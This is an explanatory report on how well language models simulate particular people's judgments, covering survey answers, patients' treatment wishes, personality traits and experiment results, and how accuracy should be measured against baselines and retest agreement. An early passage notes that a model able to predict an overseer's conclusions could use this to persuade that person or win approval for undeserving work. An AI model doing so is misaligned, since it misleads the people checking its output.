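# How Accurately Language Models Predict a Particular Person's Judgment

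## What does it mean to predict a particular judge, and how is accuracy measured?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge amounts of text and produce text of their own. People now also use them to predict other people. For example, a researcher describes a survey respondent to the model and asks how that person would answer a question the respondent has never seen. A researcher could do the same for someone who rates chatbot replies, a doctor, or a judge on a court. This appeals to market researchers and social scientists because surveying real people is slow and expensive. Medical ethicists have proposed using models to predict what treatment patients would want when they can no longer say.

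Predicting a person's judgment also matters for AI safety. People cannot check everything that AI systems do, and a good prediction of what a careful expert would conclude might cover some of the cases the expert does not review. But a system that can predict a person's conclusions is also better able to persuade that person, or to win approval for work that does not deserve it. The size of both the benefit and the risk depends on how accurate the predictions are, which is easy to overstate.

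The *judge* is the person whose conclusion the model predicts, whether or not she holds legal office. Where the legal office matters, the term is *court judge*. A judge's conclusion on one case is a *verdict*, which can be an answer, a label, a preference or a ruling. A *simulation* is a language model set up to answer as one particular person would. Many papers call this a "digital twin". The *profile* is whatever the model receives about the person being simulated.

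### Four questions that sound alike

Suppose the judge is Ana, an editor who decides whether summaries of long reports are accurate enough to publish. Someone reading one of these summaries might want to know four different things: the model's own verdict on it, whether most editors would pass it, whether Ana would pass it, and whether it is actually accurate.

The answers can differ. Suppose the summary contains an error, a wrong date. The model misses it and approves the summary, as most editors would, but Ana checks every date and would reject it. Ana is right in this case, but her dislike of long sentences might lead her to reject another text that is perfectly accurate. A simulation of Ana would then be correct only if it rejected that text too, because predicting a judge well includes reproducing her mistakes. Asking a model for the truth gets only the model's own verdict, which may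 be better or worse than Ana's.

Models asked about a particular person often give a generic answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) checked this for 200 of the 1,052 US adults they simulated. When the profile held only demographics, the simulation matched a model with no information about the person 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time.

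Predicting a group is also different from predicting its members. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this by shuffling all the predictions for one survey question among the respondents. The average and spread stay the same, but each prediction now belongs to the wrong person. That may be fine for a pollster, who would see no difference, but it makes the predictions useless to a hospital trying to work out what one unconscious patient would have wanted.

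### Fitting a model to one person

The easiest way to get a model to predict Ana's judgment is to put a profile of her in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and instruct it to answer as she would. Profiles range from one line of demographics to the length of a short book. Park and colleagues compared five kinds: demographics, a paragraph people wrote about themselves, survey answers, the transcript of a two-hour interview, and the interview and survey together. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used each person's answers to 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters in all. If the record is too long for a prompt, software can retrieve only the passages relevant to the question.

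A prompt can also list cases Ana has already decided, with her decisions, instead of describing her. The model then has to infer her standards. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. Given five past choices, the model predicted new ones correctly 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 64% with ten past choices, after which the gains tapered off. The main experiments used 28 and reached about 70%.

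*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it on examples of the task. The examples can be one person's own writing and decisions, but more often they come from other people. In that case, the model trains on many people's profiles paired with their answers, learns how the two are related, and applies the pattern to someone new.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that such predictions capture the individual. She criticizes a proposal to fine-tune a model on a patient's emails, posts and other digital traces to predict the patient's treatment wishes once the patient can no longer decide. If the traces contain real evidence of those wishes, she argues, doctors and relatives should read it directly, in context. If they contain none, the model will still produce a plausible prediction, based at best on what similar people tend to want.

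The first half of this dilemma seems to overlook that evidence about a person can be scattered over thousands of messages, none of which mentions a ventilator, and that a model might combine it better than a tired relative would. The second half is an empirical claim, which we can test by checking whether the personalised prediction is more accurate than a guess based on the group alone. Much of what follows explains how to run that test properly.

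AI developers train a close cousin of these simulations, the *reward model*. Human raters compare two outputs, say two chatbot replies to the same request, and pick the better one. The reward model learns from many such comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. In the usual design it gives each output a score, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers output A to output B:

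P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two outputs have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by 2 points, the rater has about an 88% chance of preferring it. Developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. A standard reward model takes no input about who is rating. It pools everyone's comparisons, so it predicts the group's preference and treats an unusual rater's taste as noise.

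### Scoring the predictions

For yes/no verdicts and multiple-choice answers, *accuracy* is the share of cases the simulation predicts correctly. For answers on a scale, a near miss should get partial credit, so Peng and colleagues divide the average distance between prediction and answer by the length of the scale and subtract the result from 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, predictions that miss by 20 points on average score 80%.

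This second version makes predictions look more accurate than they are, because the ends of the scale limit how far a prediction can be from the person's answer. Across the 19 studies that Peng and colleagues ran, the simulations averaged 75%, but random answers scored 63%. Even if people's answers were spread evenly over the whole scale, someone who always guessed the midpoint would score 75%.

So an accuracy figure needs a comparison. The most useful one is the *most-common-answer baseline*, which is how often you would be right if you predicted the group's most frequent answer to each question for everyone. For numerical answers, the baseline predicts the group average instead. It uses no information about the individual, so a simulation that fails to beat it has not shown that its profile of the person helps. The baseline is a demanding comparison in one respect, because it is computed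 from the group's real answers, which a model does not have for a new question.

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people, 52 of which applied the predictions empirically. Only six of the 52 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and according to the review, none of the six compared its results with the average answer.

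The other figure to read alongside accuracy is *retest agreement*, which is how often people give the same answers when asked the same questions again some weeks later. Nobody is perfectly consistent, so it seems unfair to expect a model to match Ana's answers more closely than she does herself. Dividing accuracy by retest agreement gives *normalised accuracy*, the figure that many headlines about digital twins are based on.

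Suppose Ana judges 100 summaries. The most common verdict among editors matches hers on 80 of them. When asked again a few weeks later, she gives the same verdict on 90. A simulation of her correctly predicts 83 of her verdicts.

| Measure | Formula | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | verdicts predicted correctly ÷ cases | 83/100 = 83% |
| Most-common-answer baseline | cases where the group's most frequent verdict matches the judge's ÷ cases | 80/100 = 80% |
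| Retest agreement | verdicts the judge repeats ÷ cases | 90/100 = 90% |
| Normalised accuracy | accuracy ÷ retest agreement | 83/90 = 92% |
| Share of the gap closed | (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (retest agreement − baseline) | (83 − 80)/(90 − 80) = 30% |

The same simulation can be described as "92% as accurate as Ana herself" or as "30% of the way from the typical editor to Ana". The second better describes what it has picked up about her, because the typical editor's verdict, which uses no information about Ana, already has a normalised accuracy of 80/90, or 89%. The simulation has only three more matches than the typical editor's verdict, and with only 100 cases, that could easily be luck.

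### Why a model can beat the retest

A predictor's accuracy can exceed a person's retest agreement. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time and occasionally slips because of her mood or a misread word. Her answers on two occasions match if she gives the usual answer both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or slips both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so her retest agreement is 82%. A predictor that always names her usual answer is right 90% of the time, which makes its normalised accuracy 110% (90 / 82).

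This is because a retest compares two noisy answers, whereas a prediction of the usual answer adds no noise of its own. More generally, if a person gives the usual answer with probability p, her retest agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which is lower than p when p is between one half and one.

If Ana's 90% retest agreement comes from slips of this kind, equally likely on every case, then she gives her usual verdict about 94.7% of the time. A perfect predictor of her usual verdicts would get about 95 right, not 90, and the simulation's three extra matches close only about 20% of the gap. This calculation assumes that her two answers are independent apart from her usual verdict. But she may remember her first answer and repeat it for consistency, which would make her look steadier than she is. Retest agreement is therefore a useful benchmark, but a simulation that reaches it could still improve.

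### Telling people apart

Accuracy reflects two skills, knowing which answers are common and knowing who will answer differently. To isolate the second, we subtract the average human answer to a question from a person's own answer, which gives that person's *deviation*. If people rate a politician 40 out of 100 on average and Ana says 65, her deviation is +25. Ahn and colleagues also split deviations into a lasting part and noise, but the plain deviation is enough to define the next measure.

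*Within-question correlation* takes one question at a time and asks whether the people for whom the model predicts higher answers really do give higher answers. Write x for a person's answer and p for the model's prediction, and let the averages run over everyone who answered that question:

r = Σ(x − average x)(p − average p) ÷ √[Σ(x − average x)² × Σ(p − average p)²]

A correlation (r) of 1 means the predicted differences between people line up perfectly with the real ones, and 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers average r over the questions, and in Peng and colleagues' studies the average was about 0.2. The square of r is the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, so an r of 0.2 means they account for roughly 4%.

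"Within-question" matters because a correlation that pools different questions can be high even when the model does not distinguish between people. Suppose three people rate how much they enjoy two things on a scale from 0 to 10. They give music 8, 9 and 10, and queueing 1, 2 and 3. A model predicts 9 for everyone on music and 2 for everyone on queueing. Across all six answers the correlation is 0.97, but only because the model predicted that people enjoy music more than queueing. Some published correlations mix questions in a similar way. Peng and colleagues note that Park's team reported a higher correlation but computed it across questions for each participant, whereas their own is computed across participants for each question. The two numbers measure different things and are not directly comparable.

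Within-question correlation can be high even when every prediction is wrong. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for people who answer 8, 9 and 10 correlate perfectly. A simulation can also improve on one measure while barely changing on the other. On a question about feeling a lack of control in Peng and colleagues' studies, moving from a demographic profile to the full one raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 89% to 91%. Most people's answers were similar, so accuracy had little room to improve, but the fuller profile helped the model rank people by their answers.

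Noise also lowers correlations, and the standard adjustment is Spearman's correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sides' reliabilities. If a simulation correlates 0.40 with people's answers, people correlate 0.64 with themselves on a retest, and the simulation gives identical answers on every run, the corrected correlation is 0.40/√(0.64 × 1), or 0.50. Park and colleagues apply this correction using both the participants' retest and a repeat run of the simulation. The result estimates how well the simulation tracks people's stable answers, but the correction doesn't make any individual prediction more accurate.

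### How well do people predict each other?

When a patient cannot make a medical decision, the law in most US states directs doctors to a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that tested whether surrogates can do this. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had picked were no more accurate than the default next of kin, and in the pooled data, discussing treatment wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy either.

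That last finding is less settled than the first. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives later figures for patients with dementia, with a median agreement of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. In one of the studies it lists, a 1994 study of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

Surrogates' 68% accuracy may show almost no personal knowledge of the patient when compared with the most-common-answer baseline. A year later, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the same three researchers (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a crude rule. The rule was to assume that the patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right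 in 78.4% of the same cases. Both scored above 68%, probably because the scenarios that allowed a comparison were easier. The rule drew on surveys of Americans in general and used nothing about the patient except the medical situation.

A study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how this happens. Surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall. In the first scenario, a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "drug" for everyone would have been right more often. Guessing the most common answer would also have been more accurate in the next two scenarios, at 90.5% compared with the surrogates' 87%, and 78.5% compared with 74%.

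The researchers also computed *kappa*, which compares agreement with the amount that chance would produce given how often each side says yes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the first scenario, chance would produce about 95% agreement, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or 0.18. In the fourth scenario, kappa is slightly below zero.

Patients are also inconsistent, which partly excuses their families' errors. Roughly 30% of patients change their stated preferences in unpredictable ways, according to a review that *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites. This figure isn't comparable to the surrogates' 32% error rate, because it counts patients who change their minds over time and through illness, while the error rate counts wrong guesses about what a patient said in a survey.

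Newer predictors do about as well as relatives or slightly better. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to train conventional machine-learning models, not language models, to predict whether each person would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. The models were up to 70.6% accurate and did better than the participants' own partners.

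With GPT-4 given 28 past choices, Cheng and colleagues got about the same figure, which they describe as comparable to surrogates. A second study from the group, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), concerned offers of donor kidneys. Accuracy rose from 75.5% with one past choice to 80.0% with five, which suggests the model learned something from the individual's record. A single past choice reveals little about anyone, so most of the 75.5% probably reflects what nearly everybody wants from a kidney. Both studies used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from real patients' data. In the kidney study, a statistical formula produced each choice, which likely made the choices easier to predict than a real patient's.

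How researchers collect verdicts also matters, because a prediction only counts as one if the judge reaches her verdict without seeing it. People who planned their future care with an AI agent agreed with it 86.7% of the time, but Choo, a researcher quoted in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, warned against treating that as success. The agent may have captured people's values, or people may have gone along with it. In about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant changed their mind to agree with it.

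Personality is the other area with a long record of people judging people. The predictor estimates a trait score rather than a verdict on a case, but the scoring resembles within-question correlation. It measures, for one trait at a time, whether the predictor ranks people as their own questionnaires do, so guessing the average for everyone gets no credit. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from a model that saw only which Facebook pages they had "liked" correlated 0.56 with their self-reported traits, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' ratings. According to the University of Cambridge's account, *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 for a family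 member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227.

The comparison slightly favored the model. The friends rated each person on a 10-item form, which is less precise than the 100-item questionnaire that provided the correct answers, and the model had trained on thousands of those answers. A friend might also notice things that a person won't admit on a questionnaire, which would count as errors under this scoring method. Still, a correlation of about 0.5 is a reasonable estimate of how accurately people judge someone they know socially.

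Language models can sometimes reach that range from ordinary talk. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models people's spontaneous streams of thought and transcripts of daily video diaries, with no special training for the task. The models' trait scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better, and averaging the models' scores worked best. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), scores from a guided conversation correlated between 0.38 and 0.58 with a standard questionnaire. Participants rated the two methods as equally accurate, about 4 out of 5, even for traits where the scores differed significantly, so a person's sense that a score is accurate is poor evidence that it is.

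A third study, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), got a very different result using interviews with 518 people about their lives and stressful experiences. GPT-5 mini, given the transcripts and asked for trait scores, did poorly on every trait. After fine-tuning on 80% of the participants, the related GPT-4.1 mini reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness among the rest, in the better of two runs. The fine-tuned model predicted the same scores well, so the short questionnaire used to measure them cannot explain why prompting failed.

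But it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model learned to predict differences between individuals. The interviews came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured adults, first-year students and members of the community. Each study asked its own questions, so the model could learn to recognise a firefighter's interview and predict the average firefighter's score. If the groups' average scores differ enough, that alone would produce a substantial correlation. Computing the correlation within each group would show whether the model also predicts differences between people in the same group.

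## How accurately do models predict a person's survey answers?

The most detailed test of survey prediction so far also uses interviews as profiles. In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 US adults, roughly matched to the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a 99-question script that other researchers had written for a study of American life and added its own follow-ups. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions. They also filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

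In the current revision of the paper, the simulations run on Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. The researchers always withheld the answer the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated one of the interviewer's, such as whether the person was born in the US, and kept the other 150.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
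| Most-common-answer baseline | 59.3% | 0% |
| Paragraph people wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, after fine-tuning | 75.2% | 79% |
| Retest agreement | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics barely help a model predict a person's survey answers. Given someone's ideology, party, race, gender and age, the model is one point more accurate than guessing the most common answer, though its normalised accuracy is 77%. An interview adds another nine points, and the full profile closes two-thirds of the gap between predicting the typical American's answers and predicting the particular person's.

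The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download. The researchers trained it on other participants' profiles and their answers to the same questions, so this method only works if you have already surveyed a lot of people. Fine-tuning on demographics alone reached only 62.2%, which suggests that information about the person matters much more than the training. Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, scored 72.6% when trained on other people's answers. Claude matched that without being given anyone else's answers to the question.

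Many articles about digital twins quote a different number from this project, 85%. That is the normalised accuracy of the interview simulations run with OpenAI's GPT-4o in an earlier version of the paper. In the revision, GPT-4o's interview simulations get 65.6% of answers right, for a normalised accuracy of 83%. The drop probably comes from removing the 27 overlapping questions. With Opus 5.5, normalised accuracy is 88%, or 92% when survey answers are added to the interviews.

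Using the newer model raised accuracy by about four points whether the profile was an interview (65.6% to 69.4%) or only demographics (56.2% to 60.4%). The benefit of an interview stayed at about nine points, so the newer model seems to be better at guessing what Americans in general say.

### What the interview adds

Some of the benefit comes from simply looking up answers in the interview transcripts. Park's team had Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and check them against the survey. On average, people had stated their answers to 10.5% of the questions in the interview, and had stated or implied them for 41.4%. For example, someone who mentions having been on disability for 17 years has no supervisor at work, and someone who prefers credit unions because of "the way banks have been going lately" probably has little confidence in banks. People often mentioned facts about their lives,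 but they stated or implied answers to only about a quarter of the questions on political attitudes.

The interview simulations still beat the demographic ones by about five points on questions where the transcript gave no clear hint. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps many weak clues add up, which would support the reply to Marchegiani's dilemma that evidence about a person can be scattered.

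A two-hour interview may be longer than necessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, preserving roughly three-quarters of the gain over predictions based on demographics. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the predictions depend little on how people phrased their answers.

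Survey answers make prediction easier because the General Social Survey asks clusters of related questions, and the researchers removed only the one they were predicting. When the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, it was given her view of sex between young teenagers. The researchers also collected these answers in the same session as the ones they were predicting. When predictions are scored against what people said two weeks later, accuracy falls from 72.8% to 70.7% with the full profile, but by only one point with the interview alone. The survey answers seem to partly reflect how a person happened to be answering that day. The 70.7% is also the fairer number to compare with the 79.5% retest agreement, because both measure agreement with the later answers.

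### Personality and games

For personality, Park and colleagues report a correlation between predicted and real traits of 0.73 with demographics alone, 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with the full profile, against 0.95 for the retest. They computed these correlations across each person's five traits, not within each question, so a model can score well by predicting the usual pattern for everybody, such as more agreeable than neurotic.

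On a scale from 1 to 5, the demographic simulations missed by 0.65 points on average, exactly as much as if they had guessed the sample average for everyone. With the full profile, the error fell to 0.47. People retaking the questionnaire differed from their first scores by 0.30. By this measure, the full profile closes about half the gap between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency, so it does capture something about the individual.

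In the economic games, using the full profile did not improve predictions. In one game, participants split $5 between themselves and a stranger. In others, they decided how much to trust a partner, how much to put into a shared pot, or whether to cooperate when betrayal paid more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.29 for the full-profile simulations, 0.27 for demographic simulations, and 0.28 for guessing the average. When people played the games again, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21.

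Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but mostly because the model predicted nearly the same choice for everyone. Guessing the same answer every time can beat guessing the average on this measure, because the median, the middle value of a set of answers, minimises the typical error.

Park's team also checked the transcripts for clues about how people would play the games. Nobody had said how they would play, and the model found a basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. People describe themselves as generous or careful in an interview, but those descriptions may be a poor guide to what they do with a few dollars and an anonymous partner.

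### Distorted crowds

Even if each simulation is fairly accurate, a thousand of them together can make a strange population. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had reported:

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
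| Distance between simulated and real mix of answers, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Pull towards the choice that earns most in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

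The demographic simulations are too alike and too consistent. If you know that one of them is conservative, you can guess its views on most other subjects, whereas real conservatives disagree with each other and often hold inconsistent views. Using the full profile roughly halves seven of the eight distortions. Fine-tuning does better, closing a median of 69% of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people. Neither method reduces the eighth distortion, the tendency to play the games to maximize earnings.

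A richer profile also makes the simulation's answers less generic. With the full profile, they match the real person's answers 73% of the time and those of a model that knows nothing about the person 64% of the time. With a demographic profile, the simulation matches the uninformed model more often than it matches the person.

### The Columbia mega-study

A group at Columbia University reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It started from a public dataset for making and testing digital twins, described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). More than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions in four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and included classic experiments on biased thinking.

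The first test on this dataset looked encouraging, with 72% accuracy and 88% normalised accuracy. The simulations reproduced experiments less reliably. They matched the human result in two of the five experiments that showed each participant every condition. In an experiment on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with something because you have already paid for it, they showed the opposite effect.

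For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the newest version of their mega-study, Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same panel to 19 new studies. 1,784 people took part, and their answers produced 164 outcomes. The questions included whether they would share a news article, apply for a job or accept an algorithm making hiring decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also answered on each participant's behalf.

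| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Within-question correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here includes partial credit for near misses. The 500 answers made no significant difference to it once the model knew the demographics. They did help the model rank people, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. (The correlation of 0.080 with no profile isn't evidence of mind-reading. Some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.)

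The simulations also stayed too close to the model's default. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full-profile simulation differed on average by 0.252 from the real person, 0.175 from the model with no profile, and 0.132 from a simulation given only demographics. The simulations' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The simulations' answers were also skewed. They expressed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and less concern about algorithmic hiring than the answers of the people being simulated. The simulations tended to answer factual questions correctly. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially respectable, apparently because the simulations tended to choose that answer.

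Simulations were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for those with strong political views or unusually high or low religious attendance. Some of this may be because people in these groups answer less consistently, which makes them harder for anyone to predict. Park's team found similar gaps by education and income, but with the full profile these were no larger than the gaps in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers.

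### Why do the two studies leave such different impressions?

The choice of model probably explains little of the difference, even though GPT-4.1 is older than Opus 5.5. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is older still, and got the same nine-point gain from interviews. The Columbia group also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, but its best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off.

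The Columbia profile was also long enough. It was longer than the interviews in Park's study, in which people spoke about 6,500 words each, and a summary one-tenth as long as the profile did about as well as the full version.

How closely the profile relates to the question seems to matter most. Park's interviewer and survey both asked about work, family, religion and politics. The Columbia profile was mostly psychological tests, and the new studies asked about things those tests didn't cover. The economic games help check this explanation because they used the same people, model and profiles as Park's survey questions. The gain disappeared when the questions moved away from what the profiles covered.

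Peng and colleagues have further evidence that the profiles limited accuracy. They trained decision trees, the same kind of conventional method as in Park's study, to predict each outcome from the full profiles. Unlike the language model, the trees could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. Their correlation still stayed below 0.29, even with training data from 650 people. If the profiles had contained the information needed to predict people's answers, a method trained on hundreds of examples should have found more of it. The language model did as well as trees trained on about 180 people, which is decent for a system that had none of those answers to learn from.

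The studies also measure accuracy differently. Park's survey accuracy counts exact matches, and always guessing the most common answer scores 59.3%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. With Columbia's partial credit, a model that knows nothing about the person already scores 0.734. A gain of a few points therefore means different things in the two studies.

Park's personality correlations are not comparable with Columbia's 0.197 either, but the choice of measure cannot fully explain the difference between the studies. For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues also report a latent correlation of 0.64 for the full profile. This statistic estimates how closely two sets of underlying opinions agree when the answers are recorded in only a few categories, and researchers normally calculate it one question at a time. It tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation,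 but not three times higher. Park's simulations probably did tell people apart much better, on questions for which they had relevant evidence.

Columbia's data are public, which let Ahn and colleagues reanalyze them, but the interviews from Park's study remain private to protect the participants. Three members of Park's team, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that sells this kind of simulation.

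I would not read the two studies as an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the same number.

The studies differ in how closely the answers being predicted resemble the information the model has about the person. Fifty past decisions on summaries by Ana, the editor, would probably help a model predict her judgment of the next summary more than any number of personality scores.

### A test on Dutch households

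A third study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. It built profiles from people's answers before 2023 and predicted the same people's later answers. The profiles were therefore rich in real survey answers, but those answers came from earlier sessions, which rules out the same-day effect in Park's data.

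The main test used the panel's regular questions about subjects such as health, work, politics and religion. Given no information about the 500 people, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of their answers. Background facts such as age, income and household raised this to 50.7%. Adding a summary of each person's earlier answers, along with the most relevant of those answers, raised it to 53.1%. The best of the twelve combinations of model and profile, which used Gemini 3 Flash, matched 53.6%.

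Even this modest gain may overstate how much the profiles help. The 47.8% comes from the model's own estimate of what Dutch people say. Always predicting the most common real answer to each question would almost certainly score higher, and could even beat 53.6%, since no other method that ignores the individual can match more people.

The simulations were much better at reproducing the mix of answers. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers to each question, where 0 means identical. Giving GPT-5.4 the full profile cut this distance from 0.53 to 0.31. But when they grouped real people by similar answers and did the same for the simulated people, the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common. A researcher could use these simulations to estimate the mix of answers to each question reasonably well and still be badly wrong about which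 groups of similar people the population contains.

The simulations' performance barely differed by gender, age or type of household. It depended far more on how people answered. The simulations did best on questions where nearly everyone agrees and for people who answer like most others. They did worst on divisive questions and for people with rare patterns of answers, which are the cases where predicting the particular person matters most.

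Errors in the simulated answers are partly predictable. The researchers trained a separate statistical model to predict whether a simulated answer would be right, using only the question's topic and format and the respondent's background. It was correct about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for chance, since roughly half of the simulated answers were right. Simulated answers were more likely to be right for yes/no questions than for questions with many options, and for questions about family or religion than for those about leisure or personality.

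### Groups are easier to predict than people

Models do best at predicting the results of survey experiments, which requires no knowledge of individuals. In these experiments, researchers show people different messages, or none, and compare the average answers. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 such experiments from the US, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect.

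The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects.

The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorized the results. Memorization is still a danger in this kind of test. In the Columbia studies, simulations showed a strong tendency to stick with the default option in a famous version of an experiment on defaults, but not in a new version.

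A model can predict the results of experiments well with little information about the people in them. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. A model predicts 4.2 for everyone who hasn't seen the message and 5.2 for everyone who has. These predictions don't distinguish supporters from opponents, and both averages are too high. But the model gets the direction of the effect right, and the error common to both averages cancels out when you subtract one from the other. If it also predicts smaller effects for weaker messages, the correlation between its predicted effects and the actual ones will be high across experiments.

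Its estimate of the effect, 1.0, is still twice the true 0.5. Bickley, an economist at the Australian university QUT, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were also around double the real ones. This doesn't lower the correlation, but it matters when planning a study, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A researcher who expects double the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people she needs.

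Models predict average answers less well than they predict the differences between averages. In the Columbia studies, the average simulated answer was about a third of a standard deviation from the average human answer, which is about as accurate as an estimate from asking ten real people.

Models also predict small effects poorly. In one of Park's five experiments, describing a stranger in less human terms had almost no effect on participants' willingness to harm him for money. Simulations based on demographic profiles showed a clear effect, and those based on survey answers showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. Only the simulations that included the interview correctly showed no significant effect.

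Accuracy is also lower outside ordinary survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large projects that compare many treatments at once, and found lower correlations between predicted and actual results across 606 effects. Pooled expert forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so these effects may simply be hard to predict. Combined human and model forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

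*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the working paper's correlations were low for field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. They were also low for predictions of whether a treatment would affect one demographic group more than another, such as women more than men. GPT-4 could often predict which message would work best on Americans as a whole, but it was much worse at predicting which groups a message would affect most.

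## How much of what sets a person apart do the predictions capture?

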